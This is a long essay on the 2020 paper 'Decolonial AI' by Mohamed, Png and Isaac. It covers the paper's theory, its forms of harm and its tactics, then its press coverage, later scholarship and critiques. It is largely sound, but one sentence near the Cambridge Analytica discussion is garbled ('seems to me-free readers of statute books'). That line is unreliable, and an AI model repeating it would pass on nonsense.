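# Reception and influence of the 2020 paper "Decolonial AI" by Mohamed, Png and Isaac

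## What the 2020 paper argued and what it drew on

*Decolonial AI*, by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, is an article on the ethics of artificial intelligence published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in July 2020. It applies ideas from decolonial theory to AI. Decolonial theory studies how the power relations of colonial rule outlast the rule itself. Mohamed, Png and Isaac argued that many of AI's harms follow colonial patterns, and that researchers who know this history are more likely to anticipate such harms. They called this use of history "sociotechnical foresight".

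### The authors and the 2018 essay

Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Mohamed, who is South African, was a senior research scientist there and helped lead the Deep Learning Indaba, a non-profit that supports machine learning in Africa, according to the notes to TWIML's *Decolonizing AI with Shakir Mohamed*, a podcast episode about the paper. Isaac had already published on predictive policing with Kristian Lum and on causal accounts of fairness with Silvia Chiappa. Png was a doctoral student at Oxford. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile, *Marie-Therese Png*, also lists time as a DeepMind scholar and a post advising the United Nations on digital cooperation. All three contributed equally to the paper and wrote in a personal capacity.

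The paper grew from an essay that Mohamed put on his blog in October 2018. The Rhodes Must Fall protests, in which South African students demanded the removal of a statue of the colonialist Cecil Rhodes, had set him wondering what colonial legacies his own field might carry. (Png later helped to organise the movement's 2020 revival at Oxford, according to the International Curators Forum's *Marie-Therese Png*.)

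In the essay, Mohamed discussed three views of decolonisation, drawing on the South African education scholar Jonathan Jansen. On the decentring view, people stop treating Europe or the West as the point of reference. His example was the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who refused to accept English as the unquestioned language of teaching. Technologists, he suggested, might likewise work on the problems of their own localities and not always on Silicon Valley's. On the additive view, people keep existing knowledge and add to it, for instance by restoring Asian and African contributions to the history of science. On the third view, people question where settled knowledge comes from, whose interests it supports and whom it silences. Mohamed thought this view was the most relevant to AI researchers, who already did some of this questioning under headings such as fairness and accountability.

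The 2020 paper included all three views and a warning by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that poorer countries may have to bargain with China or the United States for AI software and become economically dependent on them. Its remedies differed more from those Mohamed proposed in 2018, which were mainly open-source software, open data and open-access science. He also had doubts then about the word "decolonisation", which became the basis of the whole programme he proposed with Png and Isaac.

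### Coloniality, and earlier work on computing

The paper's central concept, coloniality, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In *Coloniality of Power and Eurocentrism in Latin America*, Quijano (2000) described a pattern of world power that began with the colonisation of the Americas and rested on classifying people by race. Coloniality refers to such patterns that persist after colonial rule has ended. Mohamed and colleagues follow Quijano in looking for it in four areas: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity. They set aside territorial decolonisation and focus on structural decolonisation, the undoing of colonial patterns in economics, language, culture and knowledge.

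Mohamed, Png and Isaac also borrow the terms metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre of power, and its periphery is the places or people subject to it, as Lagos and Nairobi once were to London. Dependency theorists use the terms to connect colonial history with the economic imbalance between countries today. Mohamed and colleagues extend them to technology corporations, as the metropole, and to consumers and civil society, as the periphery.

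Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, trace the first link between computing and colonialism to *Postcolonial Computing* (2010), by Irani, Vertesi and colleagues. Irani and colleagues argued that all design is culturally located and laden with power, even when its makers think of it as general. In one of their cases, an Indian design firm was testing household water filters for a health charity. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres looking for the people the charity had in mind, who were poor and drank from rivers, but found few. Villagers complained instead of too much fluoride in their well water, which the filters could not remove. The charity chose not to work on the fluoride problem. Cheap technology for filtering bacteria already existed in richer markets, whereas a fluoride filter would have needed longer research.

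In *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse*, Dourish and Mainwaring (2012) criticised a whole research programme as colonial: ubiquitous computing, which aims to spread computers through everyday surroundings. They compared its laboratories with Kew Gardens in London. In 1876 Kew sponsored the smuggling of rubber seeds out of Brazil, and its botanists then developed the crop, and new ways of tapping it, in Britain's Asian colonies. Latin America produced 98 per cent of the world's rubber at the start of the twentieth century; by 1919, 99 per cent came from Southeast Asia. The comparison rests on shared assumptions that knowledge sits at the centre and has to travel outward, and that the people who have it should bring progress to others on their behalf. Two further assumptions are that one scheme of categories and measurements will fit everywhere, and that other places will in time become what the centre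 is now.

Ali (2016) argued in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* that "impulse" was too mild a word, because computing belongs to a modern world that colonialism made and is therefore thoroughly colonial. He also faulted the postcolonial writers for their silence on race and reparations. Ali set practitioners two minimum requirements. They must consider who they are and where they stand, geographically and racially, whenever they design or theorise. They must also try to build systems with and for people at the periphery, drawing on those people's own knowledge, to reduce the imbalance of power. He placed decolonial computing at the fringes of the discipline and was wary of the mainstream absorbing it.

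Other writers had started from data. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argued that turning human life into data continues colonial appropriation, because companies now take social life as an input to profit, much as colonisers took land. They called this data colonialism and meant "colonialism" literally. According to the abstract of *Data Colonialism*, data, unlike oil, do not occur in nature, so somebody must first organise daily life to capture them. In *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance*, Ricaurte (2019) focused on knowledge. She argued that treating data as the privileged route to truth imposes some ways of being and thinking on everyone and denies that alternatives exist.

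Mohamed and colleagues accepted much of this but shifted attention from the collection of data to how algorithms use it to allocate resources, influence behaviour, create new labour markets and reinforce discrimination. They called this algorithmic coloniality. Couldry and Mejias considered it narrower than their own subject because it concerns algorithmic practice and not the wider transformation of capitalism. The narrower focus probably helped with the intended audience. Ali had given practitioners two duties but very little guidance on how to carry them out. "Decolonial AI" offered them named categories of harm, cases familiar from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, a main venue for research on the social effects of algorithms), and tactics tied to tools that some of them already used. Mohamed and colleagues also counted themselves among the practitioners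 whose habits they wanted to change.

### Three forms of harm and five sites

Mohamed, Png and Isaac distinguish three forms of harm. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one group by another. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the industries around algorithms take unfair advantage of people, often those already at the margins, and keep most of the benefit. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when policy takes power, assets or rights from the majority and concentrates them in the hands of a few. Under these headings the authors discuss five "sites of coloniality", kinds of cases whose inequalities have colonial roots.

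| Form of harm | Site | Cases the authors cite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oppression | Algorithmic decision systems | Predictive policing in New Delhi; Kenya's biometric identity scheme; hate-speech detectors that flag Black and queer vernacular |
| Exploitation | Ghost work | Low-paid labelling of training data, in extreme cases by prisoners |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya; Palantir's policing tools in New Orleans; child-welfare prediction in New Zealand, aimed initially at Māori |
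| Dispossession | National policy and AI governance | The refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit |
| Dispossession | International development | "AI for Good" projects; aid that relies on surveillance |

"Decolonial AI" uses history differently from site to site. For decision systems, it mostly uses history to connect cases. The authors want researchers to examine a police tool in New Delhi and a welfare model in New Zealand together, even though they look like separate local failures, and to do so without assuming that North American or European categories of identity fit both.

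"Decolonial AI" makes a causal claim about ghost work, which is harder to establish. It notes that many data labellers live in former colonies. This alone is weak evidence, since low wages would draw the same work to those places whatever their past. The argument also requires that colonial rule helps to explain the low wages and the weak enforcement of labour law. For this, the paper relies on research by economists who link present inequality to past colonial activity. It also acknowledges that the work brings income and flexibility to people who want both.

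On governance, "Decolonial AI" objects to who gets to write the rules. It cites a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented in the debate. Poorer countries may then adopt rules that suit neither their needs nor their means. The paper argues that development projects fail for a related reason, when outsiders arrive with a technical solution and a paternal attitude. It recommends that communities develop such systems jointly with the engineers.

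The beta-testing cases give the best view of what colonial history is supposed to explain. According to Mohamed and colleagues, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, developed and tested algorithmic tools on the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, with the intention of using them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection law was weaker than Britain's. The authors class this as ethics dumping, the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with fewer safeguards. (The dates suit Nigeria better than Kenya. Kenya's 2017 vote came after the American presidential election and the British referendum of 2016, so it cannot have been a rehearsal for either.)

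Weak laws explain a company's decision to test abroad. Mohamed, Png and Isaac add that British colonies served as laboratories for new medical and scientific methods, and that ethics dumping today often follows the same pattern. They also ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies, and suggest that a researcher who knew the colonial precedent would have asked this early on.

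The question seems to me-free readers of statute books the harder one to answer without history.

Differences in data law cannot explain why the outcry came so late. The colonial precedent is weaker at explaining where the tests took place, because a firm looking for lax law could choose Lagos or Nairobi without considering their colonial past. Separating the two explanations would require comparing countries with equally weak law and different pasts, which "Decolonial AI" does not attempt.

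### Three tactics

Mohamed, Png and Isaac offer tactics, which they say are not a conclusive method. They base the tactics on critical technical practice, which Philip Agre proposed in 1997. Researchers who follow it keep building AI while questioning the assumptions behind their work. The paper applies this idea to fairness, safety, diversity, policy and resistance. Under resistance, Mohamed and colleagues ask whether AI could expose systemic bias, and they cite a study by Irene Chen, Peter Szolovits and Marzyeh Ghassemi that examined deaths and 30-day psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and insurance type to find disparities in medical care.

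Reverse tutelage means that the centre learns from the periphery instead of only instructing it. "Decolonial AI" takes the idea from historians who have shown how the activism of colonised peoples changed opinion in the metropole. Its clearest modern example involves the model card for a system that scores the toxicity of online comments. A model card is a short document that sets out what an AI model does and where it fails. Affected users had exposed the system's limitations, and its developers improved later releases and documented the changes.

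Mohamed, Png and Isaac use "renewed affective and political communities" to mean groups whose members treat one another with friendship and solidarity, rather than the benevolence and paternalism technologists have tended towards. These groups would give people a way to contest or own a system. Examples include the Deep Learning Indaba, Data for Black Lives, Black in AI and Queer in AI.

All these examples predate the paper. Mohamed, Png and Isaac concede that a critical viewpoint may not have driven the documentation and design methods they praise. The examples therefore show that the tactics are feasible, but leave open whether decolonial theory would lead to better systems than ordinary good practice.

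### AI safety and the limits of the theory

"Decolonial AI" gives technical AI safety one paragraph, as part of critical technical practice. The paragraph covers AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on intended goals and values, and the specification problem, the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues ask whose values and goals the specification represents, and who has the power to put them there. An engineer could close the gap and still serve only the people who wrote the specification. They therefore want researchers to discuss social safety alongside technical safety. Earlier in the paper, they make a similar criticism of the 2017 Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines. They say the drafters worried about autonomous weapons but overlooked that conflict zones in developing countries would feel the danger first.

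Png recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Marie-Therese Png* that she came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and through a student group on existential risk.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac acknowledge weaknesses in their theory. The distinction between metropole and periphery can become a crude division between the West and the rest, or the powerful and the oppressed, that fits few people's lives. Grand historical narratives of injustice and speaking for the oppressed carry a similar risk. To counter these problems, they recommend economic analysis, psychology, literary criticism and Edward Said's contrapuntal reading, which considers the coloniser's account alongside that of the colonised.

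## How the paper reached readers, 2020 to 2022

### Press coverage in July 2020

Mohamed and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 8 July 2020, and *Philosophy & Technology* published it online four days later. The United States was then in the middle of the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. The protests probably widened the paper's audience but did not prompt it, since the journal had received the manuscript on 16 January and accepted it on 26 May, the day after Floyd's death.

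The technology news site VentureBeat presented the paper as advice to AI practitioners on how to reform their industry. It described several of the paper's sites of coloniality and quoted a passage on AI governance, about whom the rules protect and who has the power to spread them. It also placed the paper among other recent work on power, including an article in *Nature* that week and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of abolitionist tools. VentureBeat's reporter also likened the paper to an open letter that Black members of the computing community had released in June, which asked colleagues to recognise how their systems may support racism in housing, education, health care and employment. Since the journal had accepted the paper by then, Mohamed, Png and Isaac either added the shared idea late or had reached it on their own.

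Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, which included interviews, focused mainly on race. Png said that people wanted to reduce racial and gender bias in technology without understanding the colonial history behind it. Her example was predictive policing. She argued that explaining why it harms African Americans most requires knowing the history of slavery and how later policies built on the lower value that colonialism gave some lives. She also thought that the protests had made it possible to discuss race in AI circles without risking one's career. Isaac hoped the new interest in racial equity would last.

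In the interview, Png sounded more radical than the paper. "We're trying to argue a proper ceding of power," she told Engadget, whose reporter took decolonisation to mean dismantling technology that deepens inequality. The paper's tactics would mostly have researchers keep building, with more self-criticism and more help from the people affected. Png was also unsure what a decolonial system would look like, so engineers could learn from the interview what to object to but little about what to build instead. She could not say whether such a system would mean putting a non-Western idea of fairness into a decision algorithm, or how to classify projects for writing code in Arabic. Undoing existing colonial patterns seemed more pressing to her.

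Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in the news and on social media, ranked "Decolonial AI" 87th among the most discussed research of 2020. Hostile posts count as much as admiring ones, so the rank measures attention rather than agreement. Some of the attention came from outside AI. Bruce Boyes reviewed the paper for *RealKM Magazine*, a publication for knowledge managers, and suggested that its tactics might help to decolonise knowledge more broadly. Others shared it with people already interested in AI's social effects. Royer's *Research summary* (2020) condensed it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute before the end of July, and in April 2022 the journalist Karen Hao recommended it to readers of her reporting on AI colonialism.

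### Mohamed's talk to language researchers

Mohamed discussed the paper on the TWIML podcast, and in June 2021 he presented its ideas to engineers in *Generating Reality*, an invited talk at a conference on language technology (Mohamed, 2021). He started with generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their training data. Researchers who build them assume that some process in the world generated the data, and they try to discover and imitate that process. Mohamed used this method to argue for historical inquiry. He pointed out that the process is partly social, so a researcher who is serious about modelling it has to ask about the society that produced the data, including its colonial past.

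Mohamed then tied the paper's three forms of harm to stages of development. Oppression, he said, appears when organisations deploy a system, whereas exploitation and dispossession arise during research and design. He illustrated dispossession with software that flags queer slang as toxic, an example he and his co-authors had discussed under oppression in 2020. Either label is defensible, because such software both subordinates a group and takes away some of its means of expression. But Mohamed gave no rule for handling this overlap, and researchers would need one to sort new cases into these categories.

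His most memorable example was a consultation that the South African doctor Sindi van Zyl had described on Twitter. Van Zyl asked a 65-year-old widow whether she was in a relationship, and the woman said no. Asked next about a "friend", she said that she did have one and mostly visited at the end of the month. Van Zyl knew what "friend" meant among older South African women, so the two could talk about condoms without either of them naming sex. Mohamed doubted that any system, even one trained on all the language data in existence, could make real use of what they had left unsaid. (Language models have improved so much since 2021 that many would probably catch this euphemism now. They may still do worse with the conventions of communities that write little online.)

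Mohamed asked the audience to list the colonial attitudes their field had inherited and to create a "Decolonial NLP" (natural language processing). He suggested some attitudes to start from, several of which match the assumptions that Dourish and Mainwaring had found in ubiquitous computing nine years earlier. He also named the belief that numbers are the only way to understand the world.

### Two uses by other scholars

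"Decolonial AI" drew many of its cases from the FAccT conference, where it was soon cited in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). That paper argued that the usual methods for making algorithms fair rest on Western conditions that India does not share. All five authors worked at Google, DeepMind's sister company, and three were Indian. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had long experience with marginalised Indian communities. They also reviewed the 138 papers from FAccT's 2019 and 2020 meetings and found only one, on predictive policing in New Delhi, that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting. "Decolonial AI" also discusses predictive policing in New Delhi.

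Sambasivan and colleagues cite "Decolonial AI" twice, both times in passing. They first cite it, along with four other works, to support their statement that AI repeats the structure of classic colonialism by extracting data, impairing local innovation and sending services back to the people who supplied the data. Later they list it as further reading on double standards, next to a work on medical trials in developing countries. They credit their decolonial perspective to other scholars from Latin America and Africa, including Walter Mignolo.

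Their interviews nevertheless provide the kind of evidence that the paper's account of beta-testing needed. Respondents described developers who treated Indian users as "petri dishes" for intrusive or low-quality models, in a country with weak technology policy and almost no means of redress. In cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, employers gave tracking devices with cameras, microphones and GPS to sanitation workers who were Dalits, the people whom the caste system ranks lowest. Some women avoided using the toilet at work because they feared the camera.

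Much of this harm comes from within India rather than from the West. Sambasivan and colleagues heard complaints about Indian companies and the Indian state as well as foreign firms, and about Indian engineers who were mostly men from privileged castes. Police in eight states used a Western facial recognition system whose operators had tried to reduce its bias by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned.

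Sambasivan and colleagues reconcile such cases with decolonial theory by following B. R. Ambedkar and Periyar E. V. Ramasamy, leaders of the movement against caste, who held that colonialism in India began before British rule. They keep the term "colonialism" but use caste to explain much of what "Decolonial AI" explains by European empire. This explanation also leads to a different remedy. Nearly all the respondents brought up reservations, the quotas for disadvantaged groups in India's constitution, as a local way of making algorithms fair. The standard fairness measures derive from American law, and the US Supreme Court has banned various quotas.

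Couldry and Mejias engaged with the argument itself in their survey of the field, which appeared online in November 2021. They judged algorithmic coloniality to be narrower than their own subject. Neither group of scholars used the three forms of harm to organize their own work.

### Png's sequel on governance

Png developed the governance part of the paper further. In 2020, she, Mohamed and Isaac had objected that a few rich countries were writing the rules for AI. By 2022, bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the World Economic Forum had taken up "inclusive" governance and were inviting more people from the Global South. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022), presented at FAccT, argued that an institution can have delegates from every region in fair proportion without changing who controls its money, agenda and decisions. Png called this the "paradox of participation", a term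 from research on development projects. She added that global AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to give advice unpaid.

Png based her case for giving these delegates power on problems that the dominant debate neglects. Internet providers in the Global South pay more to reach the large American platforms because more than twice as many countries there lack a point of connection to the platforms' delivery networks. Many African countries have no national data centre, so sensitive data about their populations is stored on servers abroad, for instance in Ireland. Png also discussed mining minerals for hardware, the water and fuel that server farms use, and employers who withhold pay from data labellers. She argued that people affected by these problems are more likely to put them on the agenda.

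Png proposed three roles for governments, companies, academics and civil society in the Global South:

- **Challenging exclusionary rules.** Her example is Kenya's biometric identity scheme, which "Decolonial AI" had listed as a harmful decision system. Png turned to the Kenyans who fought it. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court over privacy, equality and discrimination.
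- **Interpreting harm.** South Africa's Smart ID reminds some citizens of the register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race, which an outside expert on privacy could easily miss. Png therefore suggested standards that countries can compare, in place of one universal standard.
- **Providing other ways to govern.** Within institutions, affected people could share in decisions, as citizens have done in programmes on budgeting and corruption in countries including Brazil and India. Governments could bargain together through coalitions such as the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement. Communities could also own their data locally, or resist a system altogether.

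Png then applied the concept of coloniality to the law that committees rely on, as well as to their membership. Legal scholars in Third World Approaches to International Law, a movement, hold that many concepts of international law took shape under colonial rule. If they are right, a treaty on AI could carry colonial assumptions even if every country helped to draft it. She made a similar point about the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for the economic promise of AI. People who use the label seldom mention that the first Industrial Revolution depended on labour and raw materials from European colonies.

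Png's discussion of governance goes well beyond the one in "Decolonial AI", though both start from the same 2019 review of ethics guidelines and the same question of who gets to take part. She cites the earlier paper on two other subjects, the paternalism behind failed development projects and beta-testing, and reuses the example of Cambridge Analytica for the latter.

The Kenyan court case exposes a difficulty in Png's proposal. The activists and the government they sued were both Global South actors, and a stronger Group of 77 would give more power to governments like that one. Png recognized that governments and citizens often want different things and called for strategic attention to the problem, but she offered no procedure for deciding who speaks for whom. China also complicates her proposal, because it has a history of foreign invasion and is a leading AI power. She reported both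 the view that its digital investments abroad are neocolonial and the view that they offer an alternative to Western domination, and did not choose between them. One of her closing recommendations is to identify mechanisms that would prevent the paradox of participation. The three roles describe what such mechanisms should achieve, but the mechanisms have yet to be designed.

### Çetin's essay and the Decolonial AI Manyfesto

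Outside academic conferences, the AI policy researcher Raziye Buse Çetin discussed the paper in *Wisdom of not knowing and decolonial AI* (2021), published by the Gunda Werner Institute, part of the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Berlin. She praised the paper's comprehensive view of the sites it discusses, in a single sentence that misnames the authors as "Shakir, Png and Williams". She then raised doubts about the whole project of decolonial AI, as powerful institutions might co-opt its language and she wondered what would be left of AI once it was decolonial. She proposed treating decoloniality as a continuous practice, in which people build something, leave it behind once others have co-opted it, and start over.

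Çetin's grandfather, a farmer in Anatolia, showed little interest when she told him that AI could detect crop disease and forecast the seasons. A bad hailstorm could still destroy much of his harvest. She took this as a lesson in humility and the limits of control. Mohamed would probably have drawn a different lesson, since he cited short-term rain forecasting in his 2021 talk as one of the clear successes of generative models.

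Çetin later appeared on the Radical AI podcast episode *What is Decolonial AI?*, which also covered the newly released Decolonial AI Manyfesto. Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow at Stanford University, had drafted the Manyfesto with other scholars. Its central demand, according to Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), is that historically marginalised groups should "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". The drafters wanted to accommodate a wide range of ideas, and Mhlambi spoke of many worlds existing in one.

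Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that better data would not fix AI's harms, because even a large and precise dataset records society as it is. He said the decisions that matter come earlier, when engineers choose which problems to solve and investors choose which systems to fund. He pointed to Masakhane, a group of African researchers who were building language tools for East African languages and planned a fund for local developers. He was less definite about how to reduce the power of the big technology companies. He mentioned changing a few rules, breaking up the companies and, in an extreme case, Africa cutting off access to them and building its own systems.

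The Manyfesto and the 2020 paper share a subject and the phrase "decolonial AI". Mhlambi did not mention the paper in the interview, and he traced the movement to an almost simultaneous awakening in Latin America and Africa. He also explained colonialism differently from the paper. He said it was about capitalism and "never about race or domination per se", and that racism arose later to justify the greed. Mohamed, Png and Isaac follow Quijano, who made racial classification a foundation of colonial power. The two accounts lead to different priorities, because breaking up monopolies attacks the root of the problem directly if that root is profit, but if it is classification, new owners could run the same software with the same categories.

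## Objections since 2021: too abstract, at odds with machine learning, open to co-optation

### Difficult language and little time

Mohamed, Png and Isaac wrote "Decolonial AI" for people who build AI systems, but some early readers doubted that this audience would get through it. Royer ended an otherwise friendly 2020 summary by warning against academic jargon in AI ethics and asking for decolonial theory that developers could understand. Mohamed had also written in his 2018 blog essay that he would go on demanding "a simpler language", but "Decolonial AI" recommended a "pluriversal epistemology of the future", a phrase taken from Walter Mignolo.

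The Data Ethics Club, a reading group, discussed the paper on 27 March 2024. Jessica Woodgate's summary lists six attendees, including data scientists, university lecturers and a developer in the Australian Public Service. They found some of the language about the tactics "quite thick". Parts of their discussion suggest that they also found the terms hard to apply. They described oppression, exploitation and dispossession as the paper's sites of coloniality, but Mohamed and colleagues use those words for the harms and group the five sites under them. One of their examples of algorithmic oppression, the Australian practice of asking job applicants which minority group they belong to, did not include an algorithm.

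The club worried more about time and power. Academics who spend too long doing things properly fall behind less scrupulous rivals in publishing, and a product manager may be in charge of only one button. Employers who care mainly about growth give their staff few resources for critical analysis outside their own jobs, so the club thought some regulation from above would be necessary. Its members still judged the tactics "effective to an extent" and wanted to try them, and they liked the vocabulary of metropole and periphery. Six people are too few to show how common these doubts are. But they had chosen to read the paper, and engineers with less interest would probably give up sooner.

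Mohamed and colleagues have a partial answer. They offered tactics rather than a finished method, and they pointed to existing tools. Besides model cards, these include citizens' juries, which researchers have used to find out what the public understands about AI, and datasheets, which record what a training dataset contains and leaves out. An engineer can write a datasheet without knowing theoretical terms such as "pluriversal".

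That deals with the language but worsens the shortage of time. Mohamed, Png and Isaac want criticism to be a continuous part of technical work, and they complain that developers now treat impact assessments as "secondary tasks". Continuous criticism takes more hours than an occasional assessment, and they do not say who would pay for them. The club's suggestion of regulation seems more promising, because an employer has to find staff for a legal duty.

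### Abstraction in machine learning itself

Birhane and Talat (2023) argued in *It's incomprehensible* that machine learning and decolonisation have opposite aims, since machine learning abstracts detail away while decolonisation attends to detail and history. For example, a model that predicts which children are at risk of neglect reduces each family to a set of measurements, finds the combinations that went with neglect in past cases, and ignores everything else. Someone with a decolonial approach would want to know some of what the model ignores, such as why welfare services have been involved with a family for three generations.

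Birhane and Talat also contrasted the origins of the two projects, tracing machine learning to statistics and phrenology (the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull) and decolonisation to the struggle for liberation from marginalisation. Birhane, a cognitive scientist, had made the same case in an online talk for Delft University of Technology, according to TPM AI Lab's *Machine Learning and Decoloniality* (2022). Birhane and Talat objected to the general proposal to decolonise machine learning, which covers "Decolonial AI" and much else.

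The argument from origins is weaker, because a method's history does not determine what people can do with it. When Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi looked for racial disparities in psychiatric readmissions, they could find them only by ignoring most of the differences between patients. Abstraction can in this way expose an injustice that no single case would reveal. The argument from aims is harder to answer. If a method works by discarding detail, an engineer who reflects on her assumptions will still discard it, though she may choose more carefully what to keep.

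Birhane and Talat thought that situating machine learning within communities that can fill in the missing detail could resolve the tension. Mohamed, Png and Isaac had proposed something similar, so the two sides disagree more about what the problem is than about how to solve it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac wanted communities to help develop the systems used on them, and they hoped for "creole technologies", the historian David Edgerton's term for technologies that people adapt to local conditions and put to uses their inventors had not imagined. They had also noticed the tension, contrasting the belief that enough data will give a complete picture of the world with the view that knowledge is always incomplete. They described the choice of what goes into a dataset as a form of power.

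The remedy suits small systems better than large ones. Speakers of a language can correct a translation model built for them, but a general-purpose model has users in almost every country and no single community that can supply the missing detail. People within a community also disagree. In India, as Sambasivan and colleagues described it, a company that asked its own engineers for that detail might never hear from the Dalit sanitation workers who wear its trackers.

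### Whether reform is enough

Some critics want a larger change than better practice among developers. In *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, Adams (2021), writing from South Africa, treated AI ethics, which most people regard as a remedy for AI's harms, as itself a colonial rationality. She also criticised the ways AI divides people by race. She asked whether AI can be decolonised at all, a question she placed outside both current AI practice and the usual criticism of it. Adams cites Mohamed's 2018 essay and the 2020 paper, but her argument concerns AI and its ethics in general.

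Her view of ethics is nonetheless awkward for "Decolonial AI". Mohamed, Png and Isaac hoped that their tactics would help to align research with "established ethical principles". If those principles are colonial, closer alignment with them would make matters worse. The authors could reply that they were hardly uncritical of the principles. They noted that codes such as the Belmont principles, which protect people who take part in research, can miss the experience of under-represented groups. They also observed that a supposedly universal ethics often generalises whatever framework is dominant. They wanted to repair the principles, however, while Adams thought that decolonisation requires enough imagination to conceive of a future without AI. (She did not dismiss all current work. In a note she called the development of language tools for African languages important.)

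Ali, who in 2016 gave computing practitioners two duties, has since asked more of them. In *Decolonising Computing (?)*, a talk on how to teach the subject, he argued that computing's tie to colonialism is historically contingent and can in principle be undone, though he had become more pessimistic that it would be. He considered equity, diversity and inclusion necessary but insufficient, and wanted people to think seriously about reparations and the redistribution of wealth, knowledge, land and technological infrastructure. He also called for degrowth, which in computing would mean a "qualified de-computerisation", and questioned whether anyone can be committed to decolonisation without opposing capitalism.

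Ali was speaking about computing as a whole and did not mention the 2020 paper, whose tactics fall far short of his demands. Mohamed and colleagues want communities to own technologies and obtain redress, but they do not propose transferring wealth or land, or cutting back on computing. In their defence, they were addressing engineers, who cannot order reparations. Ali himself told teachers that students are most likely to change things through standards, algorithms and working practices, which is roughly what the 2020 tactics cover.

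Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, looked for a definition of decolonisation that reformers could not dilute. He took one from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who describes decolonisation as "disenclosure", the removal of borders that colonial rule put up around land, bodies and minds. Race is one of these borders, because colonisers produced it and then presented it as natural. Biometric systems that restrict people's movement and software that treats Western knowledge as universal would also count as borders.

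Mollema also included the mines, power stations and data centres on which AI depends, whose damage falls largely on the Global South. This adds to "Decolonial AI", none of whose five sites concerns mining or energy. But disenclosure is a vaguer guide to action than the 2020 paper's tactics. Mollema left putting it into practice to future work, and said that people should discard new concepts that do not help them to think about and intervene in the world.

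He drew on the 2020 paper for its account of foresight and participation, but he was sceptical of reverse tutelage. He warned that the idea can flatter the North by portraying it as generous for "allowing" the South to take part. He would keep the idea only if it covers any affected group, including poor and racialised communities in rich countries.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac had largely met that condition already, with cases such as the policing of Black residents in New Orleans. The history they cite also counters part of the charge, because colonised peoples taught the metropole without waiting for permission. Mollema's warning applies better to the toxicity scorer, whose developers still decided which of the faults exposed by users they would fix.

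### Decolonisation as a metaphor

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life, and that it is not a metaphor for other ways of improving societies and schools. They were writing about settler societies such as the United States, where the colonisers never left. When an institution there "decolonises" its curriculum, its members can feel less guilty while keeping the land. Tuck and Yang did not oppose social justice, but they wanted people to call it something other than decolonisation.

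Mohamed quoted them in his 2018 essay and agreed that using the word loosely makes it lose its meaning. He complained that people used decolonisation as political symbolism, or to signal an enemy. He worried more that the word was displacing "transformation", and that talk of decolonisation could delay deep social, institutional and personal change. He also questioned whether the new label was useful, since AI researchers were already doing some of this work under other names.

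The 2020 paper does not address Tuck and Yang's argument. Mohamed, Png and Isaac define decolonisation partly as the restoration of land and life, and then choose structural decolonisation as their subject. They also describe the internet and connected devices as "digital territories", open to extraction like physical ones, the kind of metaphor Tuck and Yang objected to.

Quijano's concept of coloniality is a better defence than the talk of territories. In Nigeria or India, the coloniser gave up formal rule long ago, and a scholar can study what survived in labour markets or racial categories without using "colonial" as a figure of speech. This defence works less well for New Zealand, where Māori still have claims to land. The paper discusses a child-welfare algorithm there but not those claims.

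In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that calling technology companies empires may rouse people but "adds little analytically". People under direct colonial rule could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas most users never notice a company harvesting their data. Users also enjoy their devices, and more than half of Americans have a financial stake in the big technology companies through shares, funds or pensions. He adds that real empires relied on local middlemen, known as compradors, whom the contrast between colonisers and colonised leaves out.

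Slobodian criticises recent books on digital empire and Couldry and Mejias's idea of data colonialism, but he does not mention "Decolonial AI". His argument does undermine one part of the paper, the suggestion that consumers in general form a periphery to the technology companies' metropole. An American with a pension fund full of technology shares is in a very different position from a data labeller in Nairobi. His argument does not undermine the paper's cases about labellers and Kenyan voters, though they would be stronger if the paper also discussed the local firms and officials who profited.

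### Co-optation by technology companies

Co-optation happens when a powerful body adopts its critics' language but keeps the power they criticise. Mollema cites the historian Adom Getachew, who found that the imperial powers did this in the twentieth century. They appropriated the word "decolonisation", presented independence as the natural outcome of empire, and kept the new states economically dependent. Adams feared that industry and governments would do something similar with decolonial thought once it became a tool of reform, and Çetin feared the same of powerful institutions.

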